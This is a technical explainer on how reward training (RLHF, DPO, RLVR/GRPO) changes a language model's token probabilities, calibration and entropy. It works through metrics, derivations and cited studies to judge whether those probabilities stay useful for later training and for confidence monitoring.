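# Whether reinforcement learning spoils a language model's probabilities for later training and monitoring

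## What a model's probabilities are and how to judge them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from that distribution. Developers also use these probabilities to reward a model in later training for answers to which it gave high probability, to flag low-probability answers as likely errors, and to choose which doubtful cases to send to a human reviewer.

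Nearly all models in wide use have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This changes the same probabilities, so a team that has such a model, or is about to train one, needs to know whether they are still informative afterward.

Developers seldom publish results on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included such results, but reports for later releases did not. The team therefore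 has to measure calibration itself, after deciding which number it means by "confidence".

### Four numbers that go by the name of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the next-token probability. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the token "B" a probability of 0.8, its confidence in B is 0.8. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence this way, as the probability of the deciding token given all the text before it. If the model reasons first, that text includes the reasoning. Once the model has concluded in its reasoning that the answer is B, the probability of the token "B" is close to 1, even if a second attempt would have ended at C.

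An answer of several tokens has a sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\cdot p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a hundred tokens at 0.97 each give 0.05. Researchers therefore often take the $T$-th root of the product, which is 0.97 for the hundred-token answer.

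Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make two further adjustments in *Know When You're Wrong*. When the answer must be one of a few labels, they divide the chosen label's probability by the total probability of all permitted labels. For open-ended answers, they ask the model whether its answer was correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

Measuring confidence by agreement between samples requires no access to token probabilities. If seven of ten responses to the same question amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.7. "Paris" and "It's Paris" have to count as one answer, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer before counting.

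Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes on request, as in "Paris, 90% sure".

These four can differ widely for the same answer, and a token probability also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer and its correctness label fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts, across five open models and four question sets. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context reversed whether token or verbalized confidence was better calibrated. Confidence figures are therefore hard to interpret without their prompts and hard to compare when the prompts differ.

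Access limits the choice further, because a team that runs its own model can read all of its probabilities, but a team that uses a provider's model often can't. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google stopped returning token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic has never returned them for Claude, and OpenAI cut the number of top tokens it reports from 20 in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.2. Teams that use these models are mostly left with agreement and verbalized confidence.

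### The training stages in brief

A base model is trained on one task, predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the training text, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss but trains the model to imitate chosen answers to questions and instructions.

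Three further methods train on some judgment of the answer as a whole, and "reward training" will serve as the name for all of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to score well with the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the goal in a form equivalent to

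$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model at the start. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each compared with its probability under the starting model.

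Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective and put an automatic check in place of the reward model. A math answer that matches the key earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of answers to one question and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

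Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Developers combine the stages in different orders. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one complete sequence for an open model, in which the base model goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They also release versions that go straight from the base model to RLVR.

### Calibration, discrimination and spread

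People use "good confidence" for at least three properties, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

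$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result depends on the choice of bins, which papers rarely justify. The effect can be modest, though. When Kim and Kang switched between ways of estimating ECE, the gap between token and verbalized confidence changed by 0.005 to 0.027, compared with 0.287 when they changed the prompt.

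More seriously, ECE is zero if every answer has the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. These scores provide no information about any particular answer. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such predictions as calibrated but uninformative.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

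$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that this single number combines calibration, how well the confidences separate cases (the "resolution"), and the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its measure is the AUROC:

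$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and $s^{-}$ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet: draw one answer of each kind, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and the AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip. Only the order of the scores counts, so stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the AUROC where it was.

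Spread concerns what happens when the model faces one question many times. Its measure is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the vocabulary at a single step. Answer entropy is the entropy over the final answers to a repeated question. Ten samples that all give the same answer have an answer entropy of 0, and a split of six to four has an entropy of 0.67 with natural logarithms. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that says "Lyon" ten times when asked for the capital of France gets the same 0 as one that says "Paris" ten times.

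### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer ten questions, and each gets the same six right. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mean confidence | 0.600 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0 | 0.374 | 0.390 |
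| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.361 | 0.392 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and each tie earns half a point. Model B has a very poor ECE because it assigns 95% confidence to answers that are always wrong, yet it ranks the right answer higher in all 24 pairs. Its Brier score is also worse than Model A's, so a team that chose by either ECE or Brier score would pick Model A, even though its probabilities can't help identify errors.

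Model B is also the one that a team can repair. The team can fit a rule on questions with known answers that maps 0.99 to nearly 1 and 0.95 to nearly 0, which makes the model both calibrated and sharp. Temperature scaling, the most common type of rule, divides the log-odds of every confidence by a single constant. For Model B the best constant is about 4.8, which gives 0.72 for right answers and 0.65 for wrong ones. These confidences are better but still far off. A rule with a slope and an offset gets close to 1 and 0.

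No such rule can raise Model C's AUROC above 0.5, because a function of the score must give the same output for identical inputs. A rule that changes 0.99 to 0.6 reduces the ECE to zero, but it makes Model C equivalent to Model A.

Models that have been tested often resemble a milder version of Model B. Xie and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on trivia questions without supporting text. It answered 53% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411.

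Some apparent cases of Model C come from rounding. For the two models whose token probabilities were available, *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that 65–94% of the confidence scores were above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals creates ties. Applying temperature scaling before rounding separated the scores again. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of cases it could handle at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%. With exact, unrounded thresholds, the same scaling did not change the ranking. A team that thinks it has a Model C should check the unrounded scores first.

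### What each use needs

The uses differ in which answers they compare. A reward compares answers to the same question. Under GRPO, if every answer in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When the scores do differ, the size of the differences hardly matters, because the formula divides by the scores' standard deviation. If Model B's ten scores belonged to ten answers to one question, the right answers would get an advantage of 0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22, the same as with true labels of 1 and 0. The division magnifies a tiny misleading difference just as much.

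A score can do well on standard metrics without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score that assigns 0.95 to every answer on an easy question and 0.05 to every answer on a hard one is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC is 0.95. Yet it can't separate right from wrong answers to any one question, because it gives them all the same value.

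Their experiments with nine models and four datasets show the same tension. They weighted votes among sampled answers by confidence and counted how many samples this saved compared with a plain majority vote. In the best-calibrated method, the model rated its own answer by stating 0 or 1. This method had an ECE of 0.005 after temperature scaling and saved 10% of the samples. Using the probability of the token "1" in a similar self-assessment had an ECE of 0.030 and saved 46%. In their survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) conclude that for choosing among answers, a signal that separates them sharply is more useful than one that is calibrated overall. The evidence supports this, although even the token-probability method ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 62% of pairs from the same question.

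A confidence monitor, which flags or escalates doubtful outputs, mostly compares answers to different questions. A score that separates easy questions from hard ones would work very well for this, and ordinary AUROC is the right test. But a score that mainly reflects question difficulty may not track changes in the model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of the same model. On quiz questions, agreement between samples from the open model Marin 8B had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.890 for an estimator trained on the checkpoints being tested. On questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong, sample agreement fell to 0.760 and the trained estimator to 0.825. An AUROC measured before a round of training is therefore weak evidence of how well the score will work on the model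 afterwards.

A fixed threshold also requires calibration if it is calculated from costs. Suppose a human review costs 1, a missed error costs 10, and reviewers catch every error. Review then has the lower expected cost whenever confidence is below 0.9. Before repair, Model B sends nothing to review and misses four errors, at a cost of 40. Model A sends all ten answers, at a cost of 10. After repair, Model B sends only the four wrong answers, at a cost of 4. A team can instead choose the threshold from labeled examples, say 0.97 for Model B, but that threshold is reliable only while the model and prompt stay the same.

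Semantic entropy also requires the samples to vary. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, the entropy is zero whether that answer is right or wrong, and drawing more samples does not help.

| Use | What the signal must do | What to measure | Which example model serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for further training | Rank answers to the same question | Share of right/wrong pairs within a question in the correct order | Unknown: one answer per question cannot show it |
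| Monitor that sorts cases for review | Rank answers across questions | AUROC | B, as it stands |
| Fixed threshold based on costs | Match accuracy, and separate cases | ECE and reliability by bin, with AUROC | B, after rescaling |
| Semantic entropy | Vary across samples when the model is unsure | Answer entropy over repeated samples | Unknown: it takes repeated samples |

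## Why training on rewards changes the probabilities

Pretraining and reward training adjust the same probabilities, but pretraining scores the probability the model gave to text from its training data, while reward training scores the answers the model produces. A right answer gets the same reward whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.99. This difference explains much of what happens to calibration. The loss of variety also has other causes, and one common kind of overconfidence can arise without any reward.

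### Why a base model can be calibrated at all

The pretraining loss applies to single tokens and doesn't refer to the meaning of an answer. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answer directly are mostly well calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement between sampled answers. Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction.

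Take all the questions on which 70% of a model's samples agree on one answer, and suppose that this answer is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favored answer ("Paris", "It's Paris") by 0.64, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The favored answer drops to 60%. The wordings keep their proportions to one another, so the only part of the cross-entropy that changes is the part that depends on whether the favored answer is right. It was

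$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3=0.696$$

and it becomes

$$-0.6\log 0.6-0.4\log 0.4=0.673.$$

The general form of this correction is

$$p'(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)}\ \text{ if } z \text{ expresses the favored answer,}\qquad p'(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $z$ is a complete response, $c$ is the model's confidence in its favored answer to question $x$, and $\tau$ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its expected cross-entropy loss there. This is because the slope of the loss at $\tau=0$ equals confidence minus accuracy at each confidence level, and the loss is convex in $\tau$, so when the slope is zero, no choice of $\tau$ helps. They also prove an approximate version, in which a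 model is close to calibrated if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its loss by much.

The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping responses, but it doesn't prove that real base models have reached this point. Proving that requires two more steps, which the paper presents as conjectures with partial support.

One explanation is that pretraining will already have made any easily learned correction that would lower the network's loss on new text. Earlier theoretical work proves something similar for simpler networks.

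The other conjecture is that this correction is easy to learn, which isn't obvious for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to change the probability of its first token, so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has this estimate at every point in the response, a small additional circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities. They don't prove that training finds this circuit.

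Together, these steps imply that a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. The paper tests this by training small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each module had to predict, from the question alone, which answers its model would give to grade-school math problems. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This is a correlation within one model family and one dataset, but a team can measure how predictable a model's answers are without an answer key.

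Written reasoning often breaks the condition. On a hard math problem, the model can't predict its final answer because it hasn't worked it out yet. This can make the model overconfident or underconfident. Base models that reasoned through grade-school problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but only a modest share of the samples gave it.

The theorem also concerns loss on the test questions, not on the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they are also trained on cross-entropy. Their developers care about accuracy and often keep training after the test loss has started to rise, while developers of language models usually stop before that. SFT that makes many passes over a small dataset could also produce overconfidence, so training on cross-entropy doesn't by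 itself guarantee calibrated probabilities.

### What a reward leaves out

For one question, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, RLVR maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

which is the total probability of the right outputs. This is linear in the probabilities. Cross-entropy contains a logarithm, which makes the loss grow without limit as the probability of the observed answer approaches zero. The linear objective has no such penalty, and a linear function over a set of probability distributions always has a maximum at a corner, where one output has all the probability.

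*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that, without regularization, a policy can be optimal while putting probability 1 on a single correct output. Its appendix acknowledges that any mixture of correct outputs earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't require the model to drop all but one, though it doesn't reward keeping the others either.

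A model that puts all its probability on one right answer is also calibrated, since it is certain and correct. The damage occurs on questions where the model can't tell which answer is right. Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model, so it has to give answer A the same probability $q$ on all of them, but A is right for 60 and B for the other 40.

| Probability of A | Average cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
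|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.560 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.600 |

Cross-entropy is lowest at $q=0.60$, which matches the frequencies. Expected accuracy is $0.4+0.2q$, so it keeps rising until the model always answers A. Reward training therefore raises accuracy from 52% to 60% and confidence from 60% to 100%. This is better for a team that only wants the best single answer. But someone who treats how often the model's answers agree as the chance that they are right will overestimate that chance by 40 percentage points.

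In this example, the model loses calibration before it loses discrimination. If the favored answer is right in a share $p$ of a group of lookalike questions, the reward rises by $2p-1$ for each unit of probability moved to that answer. This is 0.8 where the favorite is right 90% of the time and 0.2 where it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes more strongly toward the favorite on questions where it is more often right, and the model's confidence on those questions stays higher. This ordering disappears only if training continues until every favorite has a probability of 1. The model then matches Model C from the earlier comparison, which gave every answer the same confidence.

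Real questions rarely have identical representations in a model, but Ma and colleagues argue that sharpening its probabilities on some questions still affects others. They reason that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a question close to a training question will get similarly extreme probabilities. Correctness doesn't change smoothly, since altering one number in a math problem can make a right answer wrong. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove anything about trained networks because it doesn't establish how far the extreme probabilities extend. In their own GRPO run, average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, which is consistent with the argument.

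### What a KL penalty preserves

RLHF adds a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, and with this penalty the optimum no longer sits at a corner. To find it, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

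The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the optimal policy is the one that makes the divergence in the second term zero. That happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$, which is the starting policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

Suppose that the starting model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the reward is 1 or 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The right answer gets a factor of $e^{2}\approx7.39$ and the wrong ones a factor of 1:

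$$\frac{0.6\times7.39}{0.6\times7.39+0.4}\approx0.92.$$

Put differently, the penalty fixes how much the log-odds of a right answer can rise, at $1/\beta$. A smaller penalty allows much more sharpening.

| Starting probability of the right answer | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.9991 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99997 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.985 | 0.999995 |

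On a question whose answer the developer has checked, the move from 0.6 to 0.92 does no harm, because the answer is right. On the 100 lookalike questions, the same formula applies to the average rewards, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of A rise by $(0.6-0.4)/\beta=2$, and the probability of A again goes from 0.6 to 0.92, but A is still right on only 60% of the questions. A probability of 0.92 can mean that training has confirmed the answer or that the model has learned to put more probability on answers it already favored, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

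The formula also multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. If the starting model solved a problem by algebra twice as often as by trial and error, the ideal trained model would too. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a closely related result, that a single ideal update keeps the proportions among right answers and moves probability only from wrong answers to right ones. So if a trained model has lost all but one of its ways to reach a right answer, the ideal update did not cause the loss.

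DPO targets the same optimum but can overshoot it. Its loss on a preference pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is how much training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. If the same answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the probabilities keep sharpening until training ends, whatever the value of $\beta$.

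### Why inverting the formula rarely works

If training only multiplies the starting probabilities by a known factor, a team could try to divide it out again:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The algebra is correct, but to use it the team needs to know the reward for the answer in question. Under RLVR, the reward is whether the answer is right, which is what the team was trying to estimate from the model's confidence. This is easier under RLHF, because the reward model can score any answer. Even then, the normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses, so the team can only estimate it from samples.

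The formula also requires a positive $\beta$, but many RLVR runs use no KL penalty. Ma and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0, and Yaldiz and colleagues removed the KL term from GRPO, noting that this had become common practice. Without the penalty, there is no finite factor to divide out, and how sharp the model becomes depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the training questions.

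Even with a penalty, training stops before it reaches the exact optimum, and all questions share the same weights, so no single question gets its ideal adjustment. For a question that wasn't in training, the probabilities change only as a side effect of updates on other questions, and the formula doesn't describe that effect.

Rounding is a further obstacle when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1.0000 at four decimals.

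A team that has kept the starting checkpoint can read the original probabilities from it without inversion, which is the better option. But those probabilities describe how often the starting model was right, and the trained model is usually right more often. They may still rank questions by difficulty. To convert them into the chance that the trained model is right, the team needs labeled questions.

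### How entropy collapses

Reward training also tends to lower entropy quickly. The standard account comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems, using several RL algorithms and, by default, no KL penalty. They measured token entropy, averaged over the training questions.

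In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then declined toward zero. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

To see why, start with how the model computes its probabilities. The network gives each possible token $a$ a score $z_a$, its logit, and the probability $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{z_a}$. An update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. The derivative of the entropy with respect to one logit is

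$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\left(\log\pi(a)+H\right).$$

This is negative for tokens whose log-probability is above the average and positive for the rest. Raising the logit of a likely token lowers entropy, and raising that of an unlikely token increases it. Adding up the effects of all the changes gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\right).$$

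The next step is to ask what reward training does to the logits. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that simplifies the algebra, each logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A(a)$, which is how much better than average the outcome is when the model chooses that token. Therefore

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\right).$$

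Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favors also earn more reward. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each token's advantage by its probability $\pi(a)$, so a rare token's logit hardly changes even when its advantage is large.

Suppose, for example, that the model continues with "so" with probability 0.8 and "but" with probability 0.2, and that only "so" leads to the right answer. The expected reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for "so" and −0.8 for "but", and the covariance is 0.22. With $\eta=0.5$, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.11, which matches the actual fall from 0.50 to 0.39. If only "but" leads to the right answer, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises to 0.60.

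Which case occurs more often depends on how good the model already is. If the favored token is right 80% of the time, entropy falls by about 0.07 per update on average, but if it is right only half the time, the average change is close to zero. A model therefore loses entropy fastest when its probabilities are informative about which token is correct.

Cui and colleagues checked the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, followed a curve similar to the fall in entropy, and was higher on easy questions than on hard ones. A positive covariance shows that likelier responses tend to be better, which is called discrimination. Cui and colleagues also take the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated, but the same covariance can occur when the model is far too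 confident in every response.

The derivation assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable logit and that each update is small. In a real network, billions of contexts share the same weights, so the first assumption doesn't hold. The formula still matched the experimental results, which is evidence that it also describes the overall trend in real networks.

The same algebra applies to confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that the inner product of the gradients of accuracy and average confidence equals the covariance between correctness and confidence. So if right answers to a question have higher confidence than wrong ones, a natural-gradient step toward more accuracy also raises average confidence, even when confidence is already too high.

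Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy is at its maximum, $b-a$. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The constants stayed the same when the researchers switched between GRPO and two other algorithms. They interpret the relation as a trade of entropy for accuracy. But they say it may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with training data that the model didn't generate.

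### What later work corrects

GRPO can collapse a model's entropy even though it makes some answers less likely whenever it makes others more likely, because the two effects don't balance. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) found that answers with positive advantages always had higher average log-likelihoods than answers with negative ones, and that high confidence amplifies an update's effect on entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also found an imbalance when it measured single tokens under GRPO. Updates that lower entropy consistently outweighed those that raise it, and the net effect was strongly negative in the first 50 steps.

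Clipping adds a bias that the covariance formula leaves out. Many implementations reuse a batch of samples for several updates and stop rewarding a token once its probability has grown by more than a set ratio, often 20%. A token at 0.5 can then rise to 0.6 before the limit applies, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes this as disproportionately restricting unlikely tokens, and some recipes set a higher upper limit to compensate. Entropy can also collapse without clipping. Cui and colleagues tested their formula with one update per batch and no clipping, and entropy still fell. In Ma and colleagues' run, confidence climbed above 0.98 even with the upper limit raised to 28%.

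Sampling noise can lower a model's entropy even when the rewards favor no answer. Huang and colleagues studied a model that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on all of them with the same reward. The expected change in every probability is approximately zero, but entropy still falls on average.

If a noisy update moves the earlier token's probability from 0.8 to either 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chance, the average probability is still 0.8. But the average entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.47, since the entropy is 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.61 at 0.7. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random changes that leave the average probability the same lower the average entropy. The next round samples from the changed model, and these decreases accumulate.

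Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy can't rise in such an update if entropy is concave along every path the update might take through the network's weights. Real networks needn't meet this condition everywhere, so the experiments matter. In one of them, the researchers gave every response a reward of −1. Collapse is usually explained by the model sampling likely answers more often and so reinforcing them more. If that were the cause, entropy should have risen in this experiment. If noise were the cause, entropy should have fallen on average because of rare, steep drops, and such drops did appear.

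The evidence for ordinary RL is less direct. Subtracting an average reward from each reward makes updates less noisy without changing their expected direction much. Huang and colleagues found that such methods consistently reduced the loss of entropy while reaching similar training rewards. This fits the noise account, although some of these methods also rescale the updates.

Their other correction concerns the fitted trade between entropy and accuracy. If $\rho$ is the share of right answers to a question, the entropy of the model's full responses splits into three parts:

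$$H=h(\rho)+\rho\,H^{+}+(1-\rho)\,H^{-}.$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the entropy among right responses and $H^{-}$ is the entropy among wrong ones. The term $h(\rho)$, which is at most 0.69, is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right. In a small Qwen3 base model trained on math, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of right ones.

Suppose that $H^{+}$ is 20 and $H^{-}$ is 60, and that accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while neither entropy changes. Total entropy then falls from 44.7 to 32.6, although the right answers are as varied as before. Part of the relation that Cui and colleagues fitted may therefore be arithmetic, because a more accurate model gives fewer of the varied wrong answers. Arithmetic can't explain the whole relation, because other researchers have found that trained models also lose variety among their right answers. The comparison is also approximate,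 since Cui and colleagues averaged entropy over tokens and this formula applies to whole responses.

A fall in token entropy is a poor measure of damage by itself, because it can mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, words its answers more uniformly, or has stopped considering alternatives. Only the last of these undermines agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. Still, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), runs with more severe entropy collapse were also more miscalibrated. Longer or more aggressive training could produce both, so this doesn't establish that one causes the other. A team that sees entropy fall should check the spread of final answers and their calibration before concluding that agreement between samples no longer indicates confidence.

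### Why the answer token is nearly always certain

Some overconfidence comes from measuring the answer token's probability after the model has written out its reasoning. Before doing any training of their own, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses from three Qwen3 models to each item in a commonsense question dataset and a content-moderation dataset. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

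Their explanation is that the answer token copies a conclusion the reasoning has already reached. To test this, they took a question the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with text it had written for a different question, ending in a different answer. If the token reflected the model's assessment of the original question, the conflict should have made the model less certain. Instead, the model switched to the inserted text's conclusion in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving the answer token a probability close to 1.

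The uncertainty hasn't disappeared, but it lies in an earlier step. The overall probability of answer A is

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\,P(A\mid x,s),$$

where $s$ stands for a piece of written reasoning. The last factor is close to 1 for any reasoning that concludes A, so what remains uncertain is which reasoning the model will produce. If six of ten attempts conclude A and four conclude B, every answer token can have a probability of 0.99 while the agreement between samples is only 0.6. Sampling several complete responses can recover this uncertainty, as long as the model still varies its reasoning. Reading the final token of one response can't.

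Copying also explains why RLVR doesn't fix the token probability. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and hardly any of them pair a conclusion with a moderate probability. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so such a response wouldn't earn a higher reward anyway.

This mechanism doesn't need a reward, because a model that has learned to continue text consistently will repeat a conclusion it has just written. But the experiment doesn't rule out that earlier reward training contributed, because the models have the names of Qwen's post-trained releases. The pretraining-only versions have "Base" in their names.

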